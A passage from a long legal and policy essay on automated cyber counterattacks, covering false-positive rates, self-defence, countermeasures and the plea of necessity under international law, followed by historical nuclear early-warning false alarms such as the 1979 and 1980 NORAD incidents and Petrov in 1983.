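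A rate of 1 in 90 million would also be very hard to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system met it, testers would need to run about 270 million harmless alerts through it without a single false positive. At 10 million alerts a year, that would take 27 years. A government could collect them faster by pooling data from many networks, but normal traffic and attackers' methods would change in the meantime.

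The calculation counts most against a general-purpose system that monitors everything. On day 30 of the grid case, by contrast, the system has already identified the malware and the command that opens the breakers. An alert triggered by that exact command is much less likely to be false than one from a stream of miscellaneous alerts. It could still be false, for example if state A's own engineers were testing the malware and forgot to tell anyone.

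### When a second source helps

Independent evidence can greatly improve these odds. Suppose state A adds a second detector that measures, say, electric current instead of network traffic. It has the same error rates, and the system acts only if both detectors agree. Of the 1,000 false alarms, the second detector wrongly confirms 0.01 percent, which leaves 0.1 a year. The pair still catches 98 percent of real attacks. The chance that a joint flag is true is now 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91 percent.

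That result depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. If the second detector repeats 10 percent of the first one's false alarms, 100 false alarms remain and the chance falls to about 1 percent. Detectors trained on the same data or reading the same log may well share mistakes more often than that.

Forged evidence breaks the assumption that the clues are independent. An attacker who wants to blame state B can copy state B's code, set the keyboard language to match, work during state B's office hours and route the attack through state B's computers. A system might count these as four separate pieces of evidence and multiply their weight, but they have a single cause. The four clues would rarely coincide by chance, but a forger can produce them all in an afternoon.

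State A can find independent evidence of what is happening more easily than of who is doing it. An attacker cannot easily fake a drop in current at several substations by editing a file, but the drop does not show who caused it. An intercepted order or a human source could identify the attacker, but neither is likely to be available within 90 seconds.

A political crisis also changes the probability that a flag is correct. If state B's threats on day 12 raised the proportion of alerts that are armed attacks from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a single flag would be right about half the time. This reasoning holds if the new proportion is accurate. But in February 1998 American officials had good reason to expect trouble from Iraq, and that expectation misled them. A crisis also gives third parties a motive to forge evidence, because they know whom the victim will suspect.

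### What a state would have to prove

State A might have to justify its counterattack in court. The *Oil Platforms* case gives some idea of the evidence it would need. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil installations. They attacked more installations in April 1988, four days after the mine damaged the American warship.

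According to the United Nations summary of the judgment, the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, that these were armed attacks, that the American response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. The court found the evidence about the missile insufficient, but the evidence about the mine was better. Investigators had found other mines in the area with serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some aboard an Iranian vessel. But Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf, and the court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

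The resemblance between the grid malware and state B's tools is much weaker evidence than those serial numbers, because copying code is easier than obtaining another navy's mines. The United States also had days to investigate before it responded.

The court did not say how much proof would have been enough, an omission Higgins (2003) criticised in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*. If state A had only to show that an armed attack was more likely than not, the system in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million, a thousandth of its current rate. The court has sometimes asked for more, as in a 2007 genocide case, where it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state. Engineers therefore have no agreed confidence level to aim for.

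Secrecy makes attribution harder to prove. Britain's attorney-general said in 2018 that states have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution. On that view, a government that only accuses another of hacking can keep its evidence secret, but one that has used force would have to choose between revealing its sources and losing its case.

The judgment's authority is open to some doubt. The court had jurisdiction only under a 1955 commercial treaty, and it rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the American attacks had not breached that treaty's guarantee of free commerce. Kooijmans (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, argued that whether the United States had acted in self-defence was not the question before the court. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, defend the court's decision to apply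 the general law of self-defence, arguing that the Charter sets one objective standard of necessity that a treaty cannot displace. They also note that the court considered only attacks that had already happened, although the United States had argued that it needed to prevent more. That approach would give little legal support to a system that struck to prevent the next attack.

### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses

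Suppose state A's system disables the server in state C, and it later emerges that there was no attack. Perhaps a test command had reached the malware. State A shows that any competent government would have drawn the same conclusion from the same data. Does it matter legally that the mistake was reasonable?

Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, argues that a mistaken belief in an attack does not normally make defensive force lawful. In the *Nicaragua* case, the court said that defensive force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and force cannot be necessary to respond to an attack that never occurred. Leys also relies on the "strict and objective" test of necessity from *Oil Platforms*. On this view, the defender's beliefs do not matter, however reasonable they were.

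The opposing view judges a state on what it could have known at the time. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively favours an exception for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes, limited to on-the-spot reactions in circumstances that meet Webster's formula. The Tallinn Manual applies a similar test: whether the state reasonably determined, given the information it had then, that an armed attack had occurred or was about to. The practical argument for this view is that no government is ever certain, so if every mistake were unlawful, a state could be sure of acting lawfully only by waiting until the damage was obvious.

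*Oil Platforms* does not settle whether a reasonable mistake can excuse a use of force in self-defence. The United States argued that it had been right about Iran and that the treaty gave it some discretion in deciding what its security required, not that it had made an excusable mistake. The court's "objective" standard excludes that discretion, but a test of what a reasonable government would have believed is also objective.

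State practice is mixed. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for using force if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. Iran sued, but the two states settled in 1996 before the court ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

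The US Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes incident found that the ship's Aegis defence system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Leys treats the incident as a warning about computerised weapons, because the crew relied on reports from Aegis, but given the inquiry's finding, software without a frightened crew might have correctly identified that the airliner was climbing.

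An older case favours the strict view. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), an article about Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, infers that Russia was absolutely liable, because an international inquiry found the firing unjustifiable without finding the Russian commander negligent. This inference may read too much into an inquiry held four decades before the UN Charter, and "unjustifiable" could also mean that the Russians' belief was unreasonable.

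If the mistake makes state A's strike lawful, state C has suffered no legal wrong and must bear the loss of a server it had a right to operate. It might not even be entitled to resist. If the mistake only excuses state A, the strike can remain wrongful in principle and state C can still claim compensation. Treating the mistake as an excuse is far easier to defend, because state C did nothing to cause the error. Leys draws on a proposal by the American scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state would compensate the victims of an autonomous weapon without accepting moral blame. The settlement over the airliner worked in much the same way.

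Even the lenient view does little to excuse an automated counterattack. Milanovic's exception suits an officer who has seconds to interpret a radar screen. State A's officials had months to test their software, so other states can ask whether it was reasonable to deploy it. A careful government would measure the error rate on realistic traffic, hire skilled hackers to try to deceive the system, and run it against other automated systems. If those tests showed that 999 flags in 1,000 were false, the government could not call the first wrongful strike a reasonable mistake, because it knew that a false alert would soon cause one, even if it could not predict which.

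A system that was right 90 percent of the time would be a harder case. Police officers and soldiers sometimes act lawfully when they are less certain than that. But a government that accepts a one-in-ten chance of attacking an innocent country does so calmly and in advance, and the law sets no figure for how much of that risk is reasonable.

### Evidence that the strike destroys

Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law further towards a purely objective test. Investigators can ask a soldier what she saw and believed, but they cannot reliably recover why a complex model acted as it did. A language model can now give reasons for its decision, but those may not be what produced it. If beliefs no longer matter, investigators must rely on the record of events, so governments have an incentive to build systems that keep a good one. Leys proposes an "orange box" to preserve the data behind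 a decision to strike.

He also describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which finds a radar by its emissions and dives into it. Unless another unit has recorded the same signals, the impact destroys the evidence that might have justified the attack, so the burden of proof cannot be met.

A cyber counterattack can also destroy the evidence needed for attribution. The server in state C may hold the only logs that show who connected to it on day 30. If state A wipes the server, it loses its best chance of proving that state B was responsible, or of learning that state B was not. Copying the logs first would preserve them, but that takes time and is itself an intrusion into state C.

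### Answering for the system's errors

A government might also deny that it used force at all. Leys sets out the argument without endorsing it. International law treats soldiers' acts as acts of their state, but that fiction may seem less convincing when nobody chose the particular target. The manufacturer may be at fault, a hacker may have taken control, or the system may have done something its operators never authorised. Leys thinks governments would have good reason to argue this way, partly because blaming a glitch can help both sides back down.

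A state has a weak legal argument for disowning a strike by its software. Officials chose the software, set its limits and switched it on, and those are plainly acts of the state. A state is also responsible for its organs when they exceed their instructions, so an unauthorised strike by software should not be easier to disown than one by a disobedient officer. As Haataja argued about programming errors, the ban on force does not depend on what the state intended.

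The state could instead plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's conduct contributed to the situation or if it assumed the risk. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, concludes that states should not be able to use it to escape responsibility for violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. The reasoning seems at least as strong for a wrongful counterattack. A false alarm is hardly unforeseen if it was to be expected from the system's test results. Under the rules on state responsibility, such pleas also cannot excuse breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states may never set aside. Lawyers commonly count the ban on aggression among these norms.

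A government's strongest case for denying responsibility is that another state hijacked its system. Suppose state B secretly alters state A's system after testing, and the system then damages a hospital network in state C. If state A had protected the system well, it could argue with some justification that state B had taken control of the weapon. But if a competent security review would have found the tampering, state A would have contributed to the situation. Either way, state C would have to rely on state A's logs to find out which account was true.

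It is less clear whether state C could respond with force. Leys suggests that an unplanned strike by an autonomous weapon may not be an armed attack, because the court in *Nicaragua* distinguished between sending fighters and supplying weapons. That seems a stretch, since the court was discussing weapons that one state gives to rebels in another, whereas state A would have operated its own. In *Oil Platforms* the court also accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger self-defence, and a mine has no human operator at the moment it explodes. If the damage were grave enough, state C could therefore have a plausible claim. It would still have to show that force was necessary, and state A could make that very difficult by shutting the system down, admitting the error and handing over the logs.

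## Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

Most hostile cyber operations are too minor to permit self-defence. They steal data, take websites offline or interrupt a service for a few hours. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* found that no state or international organisation had yet described a cyber operation as an armed attack. An automated response system would therefore mostly face operations that it could not lawfully answer with force.

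A state could try to justify a milder response, such as switching off a foreign server for ten minutes, as a countermeasure or under the plea of necessity. Neither requires an armed attack, and the plea does not require a wrongdoer, but both have conditions that self-defence lacks.

| | Self-defence | Countermeasure | Plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What permits it | An armed attack | A breach of international law | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest |
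| Must a state be responsible? | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Can it come before the harm? | Disputed | No | Yes |
| May it involve force? | Yes | No, on the prevailing view | Disputed |
| Limit on the harm it does | What is needed to stop the attack | Commensurate with the injury suffered | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |

### Whether a minor intrusion is unlawful at all

A state needs a justification only if its act would otherwise break a rule. For a brief shutdown, that rule is usually sovereignty, which Britain does not recognise as a separate rule. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney-general, set out that position in 2018, and *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) found no other state that shared it. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treats sovereignty as a rule, and Britain entered a reservation on that point.

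States that accept the rule still disagree about how much interference it allows. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), Michael Schmitt thinks that, on the prevailing view, an operation violates the rule if it causes physical damage or permanent loss of function. So does an operation that forces the victim to replace components, such as the 2012 attack on some 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which meant replacing hard drives. States have reached no consensus on operations below that level, such as a ten-minute shutdown. France would probably call such a shutdown a violation, because it objects to any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means.

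A state can also violate sovereignty by doing work reserved for another state's government. Schmitt gives the example of a system that enters a foreign computer to gather evidence of a crime. This is police work on another state's territory, and without that state's consent it is unlawful even if it damages nothing.

The dispute affects how a government may judge both the operation against it and its own response. On the French view, almost any intrusion is a breach that could permit a countermeasure, but almost any hack-back needs a justification. On the British view, fewer intrusions are breaches, so fewer hack-backs need justifying. A government cannot consistently program its system to apply the French view to incoming traffic and the British view to its own hack-backs.

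### What a countermeasure requires

A countermeasure can be a hack-back, but it does not have to hit the machines that carried out the original operation, or even be a cyber operation. It must meet these conditions:

- Another state has broken an obligation that it owes to the victim. The acts of private hackers count only if they are legally attributable to a state.
- The countermeasure infringes only the rights of the state that broke the law.
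- Its purpose is to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish, and it stops when it has achieved that.
- The harm is commensurate with the injury, and the effects are reversible as far as possible.
- It involves no force and does not violate fundamental human rights.
- The victim first calls on the other state to comply, gives notice of the countermeasure and offers to negotiate.

Software could check some of this. Engineers can test whether a shutdown is reversible, and the system can restore the server when the hostile traffic stops. It is harder for software to determine whether the other state has broken the law. Stroppa argues that autonomous systems lack the situational awareness to recognise a legal breach, attribute it to a state or compare the gravity of two harms, because programmers cannot encode such qualitative judgements. Language models have weakened the point about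 encoding, and Roscini's similar doubts about self-defence, but they would still need evidence to attribute the breach to a state.

Proportionality also works differently here than in self-defence. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a state may be able to stop a hostile operation and still have no right to, because the countermeasure would do excessive harm. Suppose state B keeps a tax office's website offline for a day, and state A could end this only by shutting down a network hub that also carries state B's card payments. The shutdown is necessary to stop the operation, but it is out of all proportion to the injury. A system built to find the least force that would stop an attack would be applying the wrong test. (Peter Margulies, in the same collection as Schmitt, would give victims some leeway in judging proportionality.)

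The last condition appears to rule out automatic responses, but a state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. According to Stroppa, the state must still call on the other to stop, although some scholars doubt that this duty exists. Software could send the demand in a fraction of a second, but a demand that arrives one second before the counterattack leaves the other state no time to comply. France, the Netherlands and the United States reject any duty to give notice that would let the other side prepare. Britain objects to notice that would reveal secret capabilities.

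Schmitt infers that an automatic hack-back without notice could be lawful if the state can show why it had to act at once. For example, the hack-back might rely on a software flaw that the other state would fix if warned. But the exception depends on the circumstances of each case, so a government cannot program its software to treat every case as urgent.

A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law, however reasonable its mistake. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted this rule, although they would excuse a reasonable mistake in self-defence because failing to answer an armed attack can have serious consequences. Oddly, a state would then get more tolerance for a mistaken missile strike in self-defence than for a mistaken ten-minute shutdown as a countermeasure. Some of the experts would have excused reasonable mistakes in both cases. Schmitt prefers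 the strict rule, especially for autonomous systems, and argues that a state that gives up control over an operation should be responsible for any resulting errors.

Finally, a state may take countermeasures only after a breach has occurred. On day 0 of the grid case, state A therefore cannot take a countermeasure against the blackout it fears. It could perhaps take one against the intrusion that planted the malware, if it could prove that state B was responsible and that the intrusion violated A's sovereignty. But the response would have to be commensurate with the harm the dormant malware has done so far, which is slight.

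### The plea of necessity

Necessity limits the right of self-defence, but in the plea it is itself the justification. Suppose state B's army is using a server to open a dam's floodgates, and people are drowning. The armed attack gives state A a right of self-defence, but state A may destroy the server only if nothing milder would work. Now suppose unknown criminals have locked the computers of a city's waterworks, and the key is on a server in state C. State A has suffered no armed attack and knows of no state responsible for the crime. If the city would otherwise run out of water, necessity justifies breaking into the server and copying the key.

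The rule is in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which most lawyers accept as a statement of customary law. A state may invoke necessity only if:

1. its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest
2. a grave and imminent peril threatens that interest
3. the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community
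4. the obligation it breaks does not exclude the plea
5. it has not contributed to the situation.

None of these conditions requires a wrongdoer. The peril could come from a state, a criminal or a natural disaster, so a state can invoke the plea without attributing the peril to anyone. The plea can also justify infringing the rights of a state that has done nothing wrong.

*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) gives an example that resembles the grid case. Pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline fluctuates dangerously, and the pipe will probably burst within hours. Specialists find malware in the control system and trace its traffic to a server near Moscow, but cannot tell who owns the server. They could stop the cyber operation by destroying it. Norway would have to show that it met the conditions of Article 25, but not that Russia was responsible.

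The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Schmitt warns that the interest under threat must itself be essential, even when the equipment attacked is. An attack on a power company's payroll computers, for example, need not endanger the power supply. An automated system could carry a list of protected equipment, but it would also have to estimate how an attack on that equipment would affect the public.

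The plea of necessity requires a grave and imminent peril. The harm need not be physical or reach the level of an armed attack, though the Dutch government says mere inconvenience is not enough. The danger must be objectively established. In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is already "certain and inevitable". Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that a state may sometimes act earlier under the plea than under the Caroline standard. This reasoning does not help a system that finds dormant malware and puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent, because the attack is far from certain.

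Courts have read the "only way" condition very strictly. A state cannot use the plea if it has a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. In the Danube case, Hungary failed to persuade the court that abandoning the project was its only option, and tribunals rejected similar arguments from Argentina about its economic crisis. Lahmann accepts the strict rule for cyber emergencies but worries about hindsight, since a judge with months to study an incident will often find an alternative that nobody saw at the time. He proposes that states prepare a plan that escalates from disconnecting and patching to more intrusive measures. A state that followed its plan would get the benefit of the doubt, even if it later emerged that a milder step would have worked.

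This proposal suits software because software can run through the technical steps in seconds, though it is worse at the steps that involve other governments. Lahmann would normally require the victim to notify the state where the operation originates. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that if that state is willing and able to stop the operation, the victim may not act there without its consent. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts went further and thought a victim must also accept effective lawful help from any other state that offers it.

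A state relying on necessity may not seriously impair another state's essential interests. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, this holds even when the state invoking necessity faces a far greater danger. A program that added up expected deaths on both sides and chose the lower total could therefore break the rule. A simple prohibition is easier to code than a comparison of harms, but the system would still need to know what else the foreign server does.

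A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency. The Tallinn Manual says that merely failing to protect its computers does not bar a state from the plea. Lahmann disagrees, because UN members have repeatedly affirmed that states should secure their critical infrastructure. He would deny the plea to a state whose complete negligence caused the emergency, though he would expect less of poorer states. His view seems better, since otherwise a government could save money on security and pass the risk to whichever country hosts the attacker's server. A system cannot judge its owner's conduct from network traffic, but auditors could review the grid's security every month and, if it was poor, switch off the counterattack function.

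The remaining condition rules out the plea where the obligation itself excludes it, as some humanitarian treaties do. The International Law Commission took no position on whether the plea can justify force, and the Tallinn Manual's experts split. Opponents pointed out that the UN Charter already has its own exceptions to the ban on force. Supporters worried about a victim of serious force short of an armed attack that cannot identify the attacker and so cannot take countermeasures either.

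### What governments have said about the plea

The CyberLaw Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, part of an online database of legal positions, quotes statements from 2019 to 2024 by eight states that accept the plea in cyberspace: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The Council of Europe counts 35 states that have published a view on how international law applies to cyber operations, so the eight are a fairly small group, although newer statements may have added to it.

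Norway's statement is the most useful to a state that wants to strike a server in an uninvolved country. Norway accepts that a victim may, under certain conditions, disrupt an operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands agree that a state need not first establish an operation's origin, but Germany expects it to keep trying to do so. The Czech Republic does not require physical damage. Sweden thinks the plea will "only rarely be available".

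France's position is the hardest to reconcile with automation. France says it would limit itself to peaceful measures, "not taken systematically, but according to a discretionary political decision". A French system that invoked the plea of necessity whenever its sensors detected the right conditions would contradict that position. Stroppa cites this passage to explain why the plea is hard to delegate, even though it seems at first to be better suited to machines than countermeasures are.

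Allies might also want to share a system, or a small state might ask a larger one to disable a server. Estonia has said states may take countermeasures on behalf of a victim state, while France and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts reject this. Lahmann thinks only the state in danger should invoke the plea of necessity. Whether an ally may still supply the code depends partly on an old dispute over whether a successful plea makes the act lawful or only excuses it.

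### Unfriendly but lawful responses

Stroppa concludes that autonomous systems have difficulty with self-defence, countermeasures and the plea of necessity. A system would have to classify the hostile operation before choosing among the three, and each has its own test of proportionality. If it misclassified the operation, it could apply the wrong test, even if it made no further mistakes.

Stroppa makes an exception for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Governments already use it often, for instance by expelling diplomats after a hack. A state can take such measures without proving a breach or attributing the operation, and no test of necessity or proportionality applies. An automated system could slow an intruder down, block traffic from a particular country, warn the hackers, or watch them through a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what they do.

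Stroppa also suggests that a system might automatically gain access to the adversary's network and leave officials to decide what to do next. This is riskier than the other examples, because France might treat the entry itself as a violation of sovereignty. Stroppa accepts that a hack-back to collect information stops being retorsion if it damages data or computers, and advises states to automate only acts that clearly carry no such risk. Most acts that meet this test take place on the defender's own network, so they add little to passive defence.

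### The server in state C

On day 30 of the grid case, state A might argue that disabling the server in state C was a countermeasure against state B. That argument fails even if the evidence against state B is perfect, because a countermeasure against one state does not excuse infringing another's rights. State A could instead target a computer in state B, but that would put pressure on state B's government, which is unlikely to change its policy within 90 seconds.

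A countermeasure against state C would require a breach by state C. Many states accept a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states. Germany applies this duty to cyber operations, while Israel denies that it has become a binding rule in that context. If state A had traced the malware to the server on day 0 and asked state C to act, and state C had ignored the request for a month, state A would have a plausible case. If the server first came to light on day 30, state C could not yet have breached the duty.

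The plea of necessity fits better because it does not require state C to have done anything wrong. The grid is an essential interest. The peril is imminent once the countdown begins, and it is grave if the blackout would last long enough. In the ordinary version of the case, however, passive defence works, so the plea fails because disabling the server is not the only way to protect the grid.

In the hospital version, where isolation would itself black out the region, a brief shutdown of the server might be the only way. But if a hospital in state C depends on the server, the shutdown could seriously impair one of state C's essential interests. State A's failure to remove the malware or repair its hospitals' generators in 30 days could also count against it. The Tallinn Manual's experts might forgive that as a mere failure to prevent harm, but on Lahmann's view the failure could defeat the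 plea unless state A had spent the month trying to fix both problems.

Even if the plea succeeded, state C might still be entitled to compensation for its losses, because the International Law Commission deliberately left that question open.

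## False alarms in nuclear early warning

No government has published a record of automated counterattacks, so nobody can count how often they would have been mistaken. The record of nuclear early warning is the closest substitute. Since about 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have used computers to detect missile attacks, and the computers have raised many false alarms. For each of the best-documented cases, one can ask whether a rule coded from the Caroline standard would have triggered a launch on the data officers had at the time.

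### How the American warning system worked

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the country's missile warning system after a run of false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how satellites first detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile itself. The two methods rely on different physical effects, so they should rarely both be wrong at the same time.

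The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less.

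Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls. A missile display conference involved only duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Officers held four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

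Most of these signals came from something real, such as a natural heat source that resembled a missile's engine. Computer and communications faults also produced false warnings. NORAD thought this happened two or three times a year, but it kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

### A Caroline rule for missiles

Suppose a programmer in 1979 had turned Webster's words into a rule for launching nuclear missiles. It would order a launch when the screen at a command post showed that:

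- missiles were already on their way ("instant")
- there were enough of them to cripple the country ("overwhelming")
- nothing short of force would help ("no choice of means")
- they would land before officials could confer ("no moment for deliberation").

The third condition would always hold in a large attack, because neither superpower could block an attack of that size. This version can be called the display rule. A stricter version, the two-sensor rule, would also require satellites and radars to detect the same missiles independently.

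Both versions leave out part of the modern law. A launch would not stop missiles already in the air, though it might destroy some the attacker had held back. A rule that allowed force only if it would stop the attack might therefore never order a launch. The International Court of Justice also declined in 1996 to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence. The two rules test only whether software could recognise a Caroline emergency from the data.

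### Exercise data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a White House military aide, passed on the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and that the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

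Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. NORAD's satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. An attack was also less believable because the United States was not in a crisis with Moscow.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the alarm still sent up ten fighters and the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board. It also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, in which Odom called the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles, then cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter. The story may belong to a different night, since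 the November alarm began in mid-morning in Washington.

The display rule would have triggered a launch, because the screens met all four conditions. The two-sensor rule would not have triggered one, and software could have compared the two sensors faster than the officers did.

Brown told Carter that new precautions had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on 6 March 1980, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out simulated data as real. This time the testers had told everyone involved 72 hours ahead, so the officers recognised the error at once and no forces reacted.

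### The failed chip, June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC rang NORAD, which had detected nothing. In less than two minutes, SAC had nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

SAC's screen cleared, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that it then falsely showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first signal, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

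A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continually sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received data by another route, so its staff could not see the altered messages.

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Software could make all three checks if its designers had thought of them. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. The new program failed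 to stop the false data, and SAC started its engines again.

The display rule would have triggered a launch on both days, and the two-sensor rule would not have. SAC was already following something like the display rule for a much milder act. Its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of a missile attack. Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), defended this policy because bombers on the ground had to be able to escape, "however unlikely" the warning. The policy made sense for a step that SAC could reverse in minutes, but it also led the command to react to false data twice in four days. SAC then changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

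The Pentagon's response is harder to defend. Its duty officer called a threat assessment conference after all the posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain the call as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which reconstructs the incident from declassified records, calls the senators' explanation "way too generous". That seems fair, since NORAD had already reported several times that it saw no attack.

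Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible if the premature reactions were take-offs, which were many steps short of a nuclear strike.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. An investigation later found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

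The crew had checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellites, in service for less than a year, had flaws, and the radars showed nothing. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that he decided in less than five minutes, "largely on a guess".

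In popular accounts, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Chatham House believes the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, because relations were so tense and both arsenals were close to launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this view exaggerates the danger. Petrov ran one part of the warning system. The command posts of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff were above him, and any of them could have recognised the error.

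Soviet procedure also made a hasty launch unlikely. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the leadership could have issued a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The leadership would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. The Soviet Union had chosen this posture partly because its radars detected missiles too late to be relied on. Podvig's argument is persuasive on procedure, but it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. The evidence about that night also comes mostly from interviews and memoirs.

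Whether the display rule would have ordered a launch depends on how the programmer defines "overwhelming". Five missiles would not have crippled the Soviet Union, but five nuclear warheads could have killed millions of people, and any government would call that an armed attack. With a threshold of one missile, the rule would have ordered a launch. The two-sensor rule would have waited for radar confirmation, which would not have come because there were no missiles to detect.

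### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice.

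Russia Matters collects several accounts of what followed. In one, by the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov, computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. In another, officers at the warning station quickly worked out that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island, and posed no danger to Russia.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal for conferring about a launch. Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev*, an interview with a Russian arms control expert, accepts this and treats the incident as proof that the system worked. Podvig doubts Yeltsin's claim, noting that no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and that some evidence suggests officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. Russia has never released the details. Even if Yeltsin used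 the briefcase, no account describes him issuing the preliminary command.

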